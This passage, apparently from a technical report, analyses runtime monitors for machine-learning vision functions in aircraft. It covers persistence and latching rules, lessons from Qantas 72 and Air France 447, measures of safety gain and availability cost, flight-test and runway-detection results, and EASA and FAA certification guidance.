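Some of these windows overlap, because four rejections in a row contain two windows of three. Counting each unbroken run once gives about 68 alarms an hour, which is still more than one a minute.

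| Rejections required in a row | Delay after the first | Distance flown at 70 knots | Windows per hour, independent errors | Windows per hour, next rejection 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 540 | 540 |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 5 m | 0.05 | 135 |
| 8 | 0.47 s | 17 m | practically none | 4 |
| 15 | 0.93 s | 34 m | practically none | 0.03 |

When errors are correlated, it takes 15 rejections in a row to do better than three with independent errors. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and engineers would have to measure the real correlation in recorded flights. If they multiplied single-image error rates without measuring it, a design could look thousands of times better than it is.

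A long persistence rule can also miss real faults. If the monitor rejects each bad image with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the average wait for 15 rejections in a row is about 2.6 seconds. If it rejects only half of them, the average wait is more than an hour. A rule that counts rejections within a window tolerates some missed detections. If it requires any eight rejections among the last 15 images, it would trigger in half of all one-second windows even with the weaker monitor.

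The software can discard each rejected image immediately, even while it waits to switch functions. During the wait it relies on an older estimate, so the wait can last only as long as that estimate stays accurate enough.

### Latching and returning to service

After switching away from the model, the software can return to it when the inputs recover, or it can latch, which keeps the model out of use until someone resets it or the flight ends. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard distinguished temporary recovery from terminal recovery in this way. It also suggested that repeated recoveries in one mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. The 2021 edition lets the safety monitor command a return to the complex function.

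A compromise allows a limited number of returns. This pseudocode is an example of such a rule:

```
for each new image:
    if the monitor rejects it:
        discard it; bad = bad + 1; good = 0
    otherwise:
        good = good + 1; bad = 0

    if the model is in use and bad = 3:
        switch to recovery; switches = switches + 1
    if recovery is in use and good >= 30 and switches < 3:
        offer the model to the pilot
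```

Accepting thirty images in a row takes two seconds. If each good image has an independent 1% chance of being rejected, a healthy camera passes this test at the first attempt 74% of the time, so the return to the model is rarely slow. The limit on switches is a bigger problem, because at 68 false alarms an hour the third would come after about three minutes and lock out a working model for the rest of the flight. A latch therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a temporary switch does.

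The model may not be ready to resume control as soon as its inputs are acceptable again. A model with memory may need time to rebuild its internal state, and the aircraft may have moved to a position the model never learned to continue from. Handing control back 50 ft above the runway also adds a transition at a critical moment, so a designer might forbid any return to the model below a certain height.

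### Qantas Flight 72

Conventional avionics have used this kind of logic for decades, and two accidents show how it can fail. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 ft when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes in all its flight data. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded two minutes later to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers suffered injuries.

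The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose to prevent this. To guard against false values, the computers compared each unit's value with the median of all three, and if one differed too much for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For control, they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either departed from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current one.

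The hold covered short spikes and the latch covered long ones, but two short spikes could defeat both. The first started the hold but ended too soon to trigger the latch. If a second spike was present when the hold expired, the computers accepted it. A spike of 50 degrees averaged with a true angle of 2 degrees gives 26 degrees, which would mean a deep stall. The ATSB found that the logic was generally very effective but could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. It knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

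Mid-value selection would have rejected the spike, because the median of 50, 2 and 2 is 2. Averaging sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage does, however, cancel much of the effect of sideslip. The more direct flaw was that the hold ended on a timer and the software did not check the new value before using it. Software that skips a bad image, waits for a fixed time and then accepts the next image without checking it would have the same flaw.

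Ordinary flight testing was unlikely to find a fault this rare, but injecting pairs of spikes at every spacing from 0.1 to 3 seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds, could have found it within 59 runs. Persistence rules for ML inputs need to be tested the same way, with bursts of bad data timed around every counter and timer in the logic.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes what followed. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode with fewer automatic protections. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they were late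 to recognise the deviation from the flight path. All 228 people aboard died, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

The airspeeds were wrong and it was correct to reject them, but the aircraft and its crew did not respond well afterwards. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit before the sequence began, so two copilots had to take over an aircraft that had just become harder to fly, at night and at high altitude. BEA found that they had no practical training in flying manually at that altitude or with unreliable airspeed. In runtime-assurance terms, the pilots were the recovery function, and the design depended on skills their training had not given them.

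The probes recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls stayed in alternate law until the end. A recovery function that held a known pitch and thrust for the first minute would have needed no airspeed data, and might have left the crew with a much easier problem. Pilots are also supposed to set a known pitch and thrust under the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

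Another rejection made matters worse. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots, and the software handled an invalid angle as if there were no stall, so the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below this limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed rose, the angle became valid again and the warning returned. Pulling the nose up stopped the warning.

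The flight director, which displays bars that guide the pilot's control inputs, disappeared when the speeds disagreed and reappeared several times when they agreed. BEA considered that the flight director's commands may have encouraged the pilot to pull up, and recommended reviewing whether the crew should have to re-engage it. An ML constituent that reactivates automatically after each good image could mislead a pilot in the same way.

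Under EASA's guidance, which addresses part of this problem, a system should diagnose its failure, tell the user what went wrong and how this affects the output, and propose a solution, such as a backup system or a manual procedure. The guidance also states that users need short explanations when time is critical. An aircraft descending at 700 ft per minute takes 86 seconds to lose 1,000 ft but less than nine seconds to lose 100 ft. An alert that gives a pilot ample time at the start of an approach may be useless near the end, where an automatic go-around is probably the better response.

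### A safe default for each function

No single response to a rejected input is safe for every function.

| Function | Harmful default | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance for a pilot who can see the runway | Leave the last guidance on the display | Remove the guidance and alert the pilot |
| Search for people on a landing site | Report no people | Treat the site as occupied |
| Steering after touchdown | Give no steering command | Steer with an independent source |
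| Advice to avoid another aircraft | Fall silent during a manoeuvre | Alert the pilot that advice has stopped, and use another warning system |

Rejected inputs are easiest to mishandle in the search for people, because a detector normally returns a list of the people it finds, and a rejected image and an empty site can both produce an empty list. In the air-taxi use case of Torens and colleagues, a person on the site means that the aircraft must abort the landing and may have to use another site. Software that passivates the detector by emptying its list would remove the only reason to abort. The interface therefore needs an "unknown" result in addition to "empty" and "occupied", and the landing logic has to treat "unknown" like "occupied".

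Treating the site as occupied is safe only while the aircraft can go elsewhere. If the battery is nearly empty, landing despite a rejected image may be less dangerous than flying another circuit, so the same verdict should lead to a different action. Adjudication therefore needs information about the aircraft's remaining options as well as the monitors' verdicts.

### Deliberate rejections

A monitor also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who cannot make a network detect a false runway may still be able to make its monitor reject every image, for example by shining a laser into the camera. This denial-of-service attack stops the function from working without controlling it. EASA names two related threats to machine learning: data in an unsuitable format, which can stop a model from working, and "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to make the model compute for longer. If the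 output then misses its deadline, a timeout rejects it.

If three rejections in a row trigger a permanent latch, an attacker can disable the function for the whole flight with at most a fifth of a second of interference, at 15 images a second. Relaxing the monitor is a poor remedy because it admits more of the bad inputs that the monitor is meant to stop. A temporary switch with a limited number of returns forces the attacker to sustain or repeat the interference, but it causes more transitions.

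The damage an attacker can do by causing rejections depends mostly on the fallback. If the fallback is a new approach that takes ten minutes, an aircraft with 30 minutes of spare fuel can make at most three more, and an attacker near the runway can spoil all of them. The pilot or the software should therefore divert after repeated rejections at one place. An attack can also disable the fallback. Jamming satellite signals would make an ODD monitor that needs the aircraft's position reject its inputs, and a recovery function that navigates by satellite would fail at the same moment. Designers can avoid this by choosing a recovery function that does not use the signal whose loss activates it.

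## What monitors catch and what they cost in availability

A fair test of a monitor has to count the correct answers it discards as well as the errors it stops. A monitor that rejected every image would stop every error, but it would also leave the aircraft with no output from its ML constituent. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures for such a test in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, and Dario and colleagues later applied them to runway detection.

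### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In the simplest version, the model's answer for each of $n$ test images is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects the image. The measures are

$$SG=\frac{N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{n},\qquad RH=\frac{N_{\text{wrong, accepted}}}{n},\qquad AC=\frac{N_{\text{right, rejected}}}{n}$$

The safety gain $SG$ is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong answer from the model. The residual hazard $RH$ is the share on which it accepts a wrong answer, and the availability cost $AC$ is the share on which it rejects a correct one. $SG$ and $RH$ add up to the model's error rate.

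Residual hazard can mislead, because even random rejections lower it. Suppose a model errs on 20% of images and its "monitor" tosses a coin for each one. The residual hazard drops to 10%, at an availability cost of 40%, but the accepted answers are still wrong 20% of the time. Switching the model off for half of each flight would achieve the same. A monitor does better than chance only if the error rate among accepted images,

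$$\frac{RH}{1-SG-AC}$$

is lower than the model's error rate without a monitor.

The general version scores what happens to the aircraft after each image. Let $R^S$ measure how safely the rest of the flight goes and $R^M$ how much of its mission the aircraft completes. With $f$ for the model alone, $f,m$ for the model with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a model that is always right, the measures are averages over all inputs $x$:

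$$SG=\mathbb E\left[R^S_{f,m}(x)-R^S_f(x)\right],\quad RH=\mathbb E\left[R^S_{f^*}(x)-R^S_{f,m}(x)\right],\quad AC=\mathbb E\left[R^M_f(x)-R^M_{f,m}(x)\right]$$

The two versions can give very different results. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost track of its position and must make an emergency landing in a city. A neural network labels what is on the ground in a camera image, and software proposes landing zones that contain no roads or buildings. The monitor then checks each zone again at full image resolution. If no zone passes, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

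A drone's landing-zone monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored zone by zone on 420 images, but only about a third when scored by where the drone would land. Rejecting a good zone doesn't affect the first score, but it can leave the drone with a worse place to land. A simulated car that stopped at its monitor's first alarm lost 6.5% of its availability when counted by image and 80% when counted by driving time.

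The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends evaluating monitors as part of the whole system, for example by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Most published figures for airborne monitors are still based on counts of images or objects.

### DLR's flight test

In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew their person-detecting hexacopter twelve times near Cochstedt in Germany, using mannequins in place of people. They published the results in 2025. The ODD limited height to 20 to 50 m, speed to 10 m/s and camera tilt to 10 degrees. The team deliberately broke these limits on six flights. One was at 80 m, one at 10 m, one at 15 m/s, and one at a height of 15 m and a speed of 15 m/s. The other two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

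The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team selected 587 at random and labelled the 684 objects in them by hand. A detection counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds.

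| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Recall matters more for a landing site because a missed person is more dangerous than a false alarm. The improvement is large, but the detector still missed about one in eight objects within the ODD.

Torens and colleagues do not report what share of the images fell outside the ODD, so the availability cost is unknown. The recall figures do set a limit, however. If a share $s$ of the labelled objects was in images within the ODD, the detector found $0.87s$ of all objects there. This cannot exceed the 0.51 that it found in total, so

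$$s\le\frac{0.51}{0.87}\approx0.59$$

At least 41% of the objects were therefore in images that the ODD filter removed. If half of all the objects were in those images, the detector found only about 15% of the objects outside the ODD, so the filter discarded few useful detections.

On the last flight, the lens was covered with tape. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge statistic never exceeded 0.01, while its lowest value on the other flights was 0.1. Any threshold between these values would have separated the taped flight from the others perfectly. This result comes from one flight with one kind of blur, and the team analysed the recorded images afterwards instead of setting a threshold in advance.

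The test has other limits. All flights followed the same waypoints over one airfield, and the network's training data included images from earlier flights with a similar task. The mannequins look much like people from above, but they don't walk, crouch or stand in groups as people do. The team did not connect the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights did not show how the aircraft would respond to a rejection.

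### Three monitors on runway images

The experiment that Dario and colleagues presented in August 2026 measures the loss of availability. They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images from 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images from 79 others. An answer counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box with an IoU below 0.7.

They ran three monitors in series: an ODD monitor for position and attitude, an OOD monitor for image statistics, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor for the detector's internal features. The first three number columns in the table are their results, and the other three are calculated from them.

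| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among rejected | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 26.7% | 17.6% |
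| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard by about half, from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they reject 40.8% of all images. Among the images they accept, the error rate falls only to 17.7%, so relying on an accepted answer is only slightly safer than having no monitor.

The ODD monitor alone is barely better than random rejection. It rejected about 453 images, of which about 102 were errors. A random choice of 453 images would contain about 92 ± 8 errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the OOD monitor. The OMS monitor clearly does better, since errors are almost twice as common among the images it rejects as in the whole test set.

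When added to the other two monitors, the OOD monitor rejects another 13.1% of the images. The error rate among these is 17.6%, the same as among all the images that the other two accept. On ordinary images, the OOD monitor therefore increases the loss of availability by more than half without making accepted answers more reliable.

Dario and colleagues note that the combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of the individual gains, and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Separately, the monitors catch 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. If they caught errors independently of one another, together they would catch

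$$1-0.77\times0.80\times0.80\approx51\%$$

The monitors catch 48%. Three monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern, so the result does not establish that each monitor finds a different kind of error.

Some of the OOD monitor's rejections of ordinary images probably result from its training data. Four checks that each reject 2% of ordinary images should reject about 8% together, but this monitor rejected 19.1%. Training images from 22 runways may not show the normal variety of brightness and colour at 79 others. More varied training images would widen the accepted ranges, but could let more corrupted images through.

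The reported results are slightly inconsistent. Each test image contains one runway, so a recall of 78.1% implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, but the reported figure is 20.2%. The difference is too small to change the comparison between monitors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems. The effect in flight would depend on how the rejections are distributed. At 15 images a second, randomly rejecting 40.8% would leave about nine usable images a second, which may be plenty. If the monitor instead rejected every image at some airports and few at others, the landing aid would be useless at the airports where it rejected every image. This uneven pattern seems more likely for a monitor that responds to the appearance of the scene, but the published figures do not separate the results by runway.

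### The same monitors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. This changed the OOD monitor's behavior, but not always usefully. The table shows some of the results, and its last three columns are calculated from the published measures.

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Images rejected by the OOD monitor | Share of errors caught | Errors among accepted |
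|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 96% | 23% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 16% | 41% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 70% | 44% |

With strong noise, the monitor rejects every image, which is sensible because the model gets four out of five wrong. With medium frosted blur, it rejects almost the same share of images as it does without corruption, although the model's error rate has nearly doubled. It misses 84% of the model's errors, and the error rate is slightly higher on the accepted images than on the rejected ones, where it is 31%.

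Frosted blur imitates a view through frosted glass by scattering nearby pixels instead of smoothing them. This probably leaves enough abrupt changes in brightness for the edge statistic to look normal. The DLR team's success with tape therefore doesn't show that the same four statistics would detect every dirty or damaged lens.

Adding the OMS monitor raises the share of errors caught with medium frosted blur from 16% to 29%, so most are still missed. With strong noise, the OMS monitor alone catches only 6% of errors. It checks the features behind each detected box, so one likely reason is that a noisy image often produces no box.

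Strong fog causes the opposite problem. The model still gets 70.7% of the images right, but the OOD monitor rejects nearly all of them, at an availability cost of 66.6%. If strong fog affected only one image in a hundred, rejecting those images would reduce overall availability by less than 1%. The 15% lost on ordinary images is a much bigger obstacle to using the monitor.

### Why the ODD monitor helped in only one study

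The DLR flights left the ODD by a wide margin, in parameters that directly affect what the detector has to recognise. A flight at 80 m is 60% above the height limit, and a mannequin seen from there fills a quarter as many pixels as from 40 m. A 45-degree camera tilt is more than four times the permitted angle and shows people from a quite different viewpoint.

Dario and colleagues tested only on images of landing approaches in similar synthetic scenery. They do not report how far the rejected images lay outside the limits, but the detector's error rate was 22.4% outside and 19.6% inside, so crossing these limits made little difference. Fog, rain and poor light might have affected the detector more, but the monitor could not check them and the images varied little in weather or lighting. The weak result is therefore evidence about these particular position and attitude limits and does not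 justify abandoning ODD monitoring.

The mix of flights also matters, as it does in tests of OOD detectors. The DLR team planned half its flights outside the ODD, which gave the filter many bad images to remove. Suppose recall is 87% inside the ODD and 15% outside, and only one object in a hundred is outside. Overall recall without the filter is then

$$0.99\times87\%+0.01\times15\%\approx86.3\%$$

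and the filter raises it by less than one percentage point. The monitor is as good as before, but it has much less to do.

The studies also count errors differently. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct under DLR's rule but wrong under Dario and colleagues'. Many of the runway detector's errors may be small misplacements like this, and there is no strong reason to expect them to occur mainly outside the landing cone.

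A better test would measure the error rate at increasing distances from each limit. *LARD 2.0* offers a starting point: it labels a band around the approach cone as an extended ODD and uses these labels in its detection score. A limit is well placed if errors rise sharply just beyond it. Where errors do not rise at all, designers can collect the evidence needed to widen the limit and recover some availability.

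### False alarms when violations are rare

Even a monitor that detects every bad input can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $p$ of images is bad, and the monitor rejects a share $d$ of the bad images and a share $a$ of the good ones, the share of its rejections that are genuine is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,a}$$

The OOD monitor in the runway experiment rejected all images with strong noise, but also 19.1% of uncorrupted ones. If a camera fault produces strong noise in one image out of 1,000, then 100,000 images will include 100 noisy ones. The monitor would reject all 100, but also about 19,080 of the other 99,900, so only about one rejection in 192 would be due to the fault.

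Some of the other rejections happen to stop a wrong answer, but they give the crew no information about the camera. Torens and colleagues propose a warning light and a counter of rejections over the last 30 seconds. At 15 images a second, that is 450 images. With this monitor, the counter would show about 86 rejections even when the camera is working perfectly, so pilots would probably learn to ignore it.

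The monitor already detects every noisy image, so better detection cannot help here. For half the rejections to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 19.1% to about 0.1%. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent good images with no false alarms, which is more images than the whole runway test set contains. Persistence rules help only if successive false alarms are largely independent.

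### Other aviation tests from 2025 and 2026

An image-based fog detector could fill one of the gaps in Dario and colleagues' ODD monitor. DLR built such a classifier for drones, and Jünger, Torens and colleagues successfully retrained it for simulated road scenes with different amounts of fog (*Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive*, 2025). The need for retraining suggests that designers should not expect a fog detector from one setting to work unchanged in another. A learned detector also makes its own errors, and engineers have to measure these as well as the errors of the model it protects.

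*Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) describes a way to choose a monitor's image statistics that is more systematic than asking experts. The resulting monitor can filter out both images that violate the ODD and images that the model gets wrong. A monitor should reject fewer good images if its statistics are chosen for their effect on the model rather than only because they describe image quality.

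Valentin and colleagues check whether the runway corners found by their network fit the runway's known shape. Software finds the aircraft position and attitude (six numbers) that best match the eight coordinates of the four corners. It then measures the remaining mismatch relative to the uncertainty that the network outputs. They tested the check on 1,261 validation images by simulating a detector that misplaces the far end of the runway by 184 m. The mismatch clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

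They don't report a false-alarm rate, but theory gives one if the stated uncertainties are correct. With eight coordinates and six unknowns, a threshold of 9.21 on the squared disagreement should reject 1% of good predictions. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the network's stated uncertainties by about 20%, because it is slightly overconfident. Without this correction, the false-alarm rate would be

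$$e^{-9.21/(2\times1.2^2)}\approx4\%$$

or four times the intended rate. The check also weakens when the corner errors are correlated. If all four corners shift together, some slightly different aircraft attitude may fit them almost perfectly, and the software has no disagreement to detect. The 184 m error is therefore a fairly easy case, since it moves two corners and leaves the other two in place.

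Other work limits missed failures instead of false alarms. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a system designed to warn a pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. The user chooses the largest acceptable miss rate, and in the experiments the measured rate stayed below it. The system monitors the aircraft's motion, not the input of an ML model. Its guarantee does not limit false alarms, because a system that warned constantly would never miss a failure.

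Reducing a monitor's misses can greatly increase its false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tests a detector for damaged drone propellers. Such a detector could supply the system health part of an ODD.

| Damage detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 46.0% |
| 95% | 69.4% |

Raising the detector's detection rate from 80% to 95% more than triples its false alarms, and the three competing methods did worse. When the threshold was set from the scores of undamaged propellers, however, the detector found 93.0% of the more severe damage and 81.2% of the lighter damage at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Because results can differ this much within one study, it is risky to compare monitors by a single published rate without checking how the testers obtained it.

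Some designs reduce the need for rejection. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarge the box around a detected runway so that it contains the true runway with a chosen probability. The system can then keep using an imprecise detection if the next processing step tolerates a larger box. This could recover some of the availability lost when a strict accept-or-reject rule discards slightly misplaced boxes, but it doesn't help when the detector misses the runway completely.

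## What regulators require and how a monitor is assured

An applicant who wants to rely on a monitor must convince an aviation authority that the monitor works and that the aircraft stays safe when the monitor fails. General airworthiness rules already apply, so a landing aid must meet the same limits on dangerous failures whether or not it contains a neural network. Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance for machine learning. Their publications on monitoring a model's inputs are guidance, proposals and research reports.

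### EASA's objectives

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, sets objectives that applicants "should" meet and suggests ways to meet them. Seven of the objectives directly concern inputs.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements for the ML constituent, including ODD monitoring, performance monitoring, detection of OOD inputs and data recording |
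| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the OD where they correspond |
| EXP-05 | Let the system monitor that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Let it monitor that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Let it monitor that confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level |
| SRM-01 | Decide whether remaining risks call for an extra layer of protection |
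| SRM-02 | Provide that layer |

DA-02 lists ODD monitoring and OOD detection separately, so a range check on altitude and speed would not satisfy both. It is less clear what the OOD check must do in flight. None of the three monitoring objectives requires the system to compare an input with the training data, and EASA mentions OOD detection alongside data recording. An applicant could therefore conclude that recording data for later analysis is enough.

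EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their ranges, and a distribution cannot be checked from a single input. One image is enough to show that fog exceeds a limit, but it takes many to show that fog has become too common. Suppose the ODD assumes fog on 1% of approaches and the true share is 2%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 800 approaches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The range check therefore belongs in the aircraft, while the distribution check makes more sense on the ground, using records from a whole fleet. EASA gives drift in the input distribution as an example of what such records should reveal.

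The recorded data should include the monitors' results and allow engineers to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Camera images require a lot of storage. The Daedalean prototype's 12-megapixel images, at six a second and three bytes per pixel, amount to about 780 gigabytes an hour without compression. The crops that its second network receives amount to only about 1 gigabyte an hour, but they would not show why the first network missed a runway.

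Under the last two objectives, EASA considers an extra layer more likely to be needed for critical functions and at higher levels of automation. The layer can compensate for gaps in explaining a model or assuring its training, but not for an incomplete safety assessment or security analysis. The safety assessment must also cover the layer itself and may require it to be independent of the ML constituent.

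### Which texts are binding

None of these objectives is binding, but EASA may refer to them in a certification review item, a document that settles how one project will handle an issue. The paper can therefore influence an approval before any general rule exists.

Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, issued on 10 November 2025, was the first step towards binding rules. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and which the aviation rules must reflect (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. Industry has also drafted a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through the European organisation EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International.

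| Text | Stage | Techniques | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Machine learning | AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2) |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2; restricted criticality |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds advanced automation (Level 3) |
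| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Supervised models that do not change in service | Design assurance level C at most |

Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to connect the NPA's general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. This is a large task because EASA's terms of reference cover all related certification specifications.

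Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA as saying that the NPA addresses behaviour on data from outside the intended operational domain. Organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. The proposal also rules out learning during operation, which makes monitoring easier because the training distribution stays fixed until engineers release an update. If a model kept learning, the range of inputs its monitor treated as familiar would have to change too.

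The draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website. The FAA's study with Daedalean rated wrong guidance given without warning as catastrophic in an autonomous landing, but only major when a pilot could see the runway. The draft would therefore exclude guidance for autonomous landings but not for landings where a pilot can see the runway.

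*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for the missing link between requirements and learned behaviour, a change that makes the ODD more important. An applicant who cannot trace an output to a rule can still show that it arose within declared limits. This argument fails if the input was not checked, so the ODD monitor becomes part of the case for approval.

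The monitor's reliability matters even more at Level 3. In one arrangement, a remote person supervises the system but intervenes only after an alert. If the monitor misses a bad input, that person receives no alert and so does not intervene.

The draft would also allow a required assurance level to drop by one if the system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That assessment should include how much the monitor reduces the system's availability, because a system that rejects most of its inputs cannot prevent many accidents.

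### The FAA's reports of June and July 2026

The FAA prefers to use existing standards where they fit, according to its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, released in June 2026, reports on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024. The paper assesses runtime assurance and contingency management, among other methods, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

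The July report, by Paul and colleagues, tests one possible process on their hypothetical level A system for steering after touchdown. It is research and does not constitute FAA policy. The process relies on three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software guidance:

- Intent: the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour.
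- Correctness: the implementation behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because nobody can tell which of its parts are unnecessary. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify every way the component can fail and to mitigate each one, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output.

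Each network has an input filter meant to block images unlike the training data, but the filter's position causes a problem that the report does not discuss. The filter runs after software that crops each image, reduces it to 128 grey values and shifts them so that their average is always 0.5. A check on average brightness at that point would never reject anything. The filter would need the original image, or a brightness measurement from before the shift, to detect that the scene had become too dark.

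Blocking unfamiliar images would not be enough either. The training data included about 45,000 night images, as well as images from the morning, the afternoon and overcast days. On separate test images, the network's squared error was still four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. A filter that rejects images unlike the training data would have no basis for rejecting night images, so the designers would have to exclude night from the ODD or improve the network.

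Paul and colleagues also accept that the network may give a wrong answer on an ordinary image it was not trained on, and that nothing inside the component can detect the error. Their example therefore relies on its three cameras and networks. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The delay depends on the cycle length. At 15 cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 70 knots covers 24 m before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were taken, it would cover up to 360 m. The rule also does not respond if two networks make the same mistake, or if the filters block two networks and the third is wrong. Paul and colleagues present the redundancy only as a simple illustration, and a real design would need further rules for these cases.

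The American and European approaches may converge. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the leaders of both agencies will regularly review progress on certification pathways and flight deck automation.

### Assurance level and independence

A safety assessment may give a monitor credit for making a dangerous failure less likely. The first condition for this credit is that the monitor itself meets a sufficient assurance level. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets two independent items share the assurance requirement if the failure can occur only when both contain errors. For a catastrophic failure, one item can meet level A and the other at least level C, or both can meet level B. For a hazardous failure, one can meet level B and the other at least level D, or both can meet level C.

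However, EASA's guidance rules out lowering the level of an item inside an ML constituent in this way. In a hazardous function, an independent level B monitor therefore cannot reduce the network's level from B to D, and EASA will not initially accept level B items in an ML constituent. These levels address development errors, so the applicant must still show that the network's steady rate of wrong answers and the monitor's misses are acceptable.

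An input monitor cannot be fully independent of the model because it has to examine the same input. The concern is that a single fault could both make the model wrong and keep the monitor from detecting the problem.

| Shared element | How it can defeat both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | It repeats an old image that looks normal | Image counter and capture time, or a second camera |
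| Pre-processing | It removes the evidence of a fault | Give the monitor the original image |
| Training images | Badly labelled hazy images mislead the model and make haze look familiar to the monitor | Build the monitor from separately checked images |
| Computer | An overload stops both, and the last "accept" remains in memory | Separate processor, and verdicts that expire |
| Written ODD | A limit is wrong for both | Test the model on both sides of the limit |

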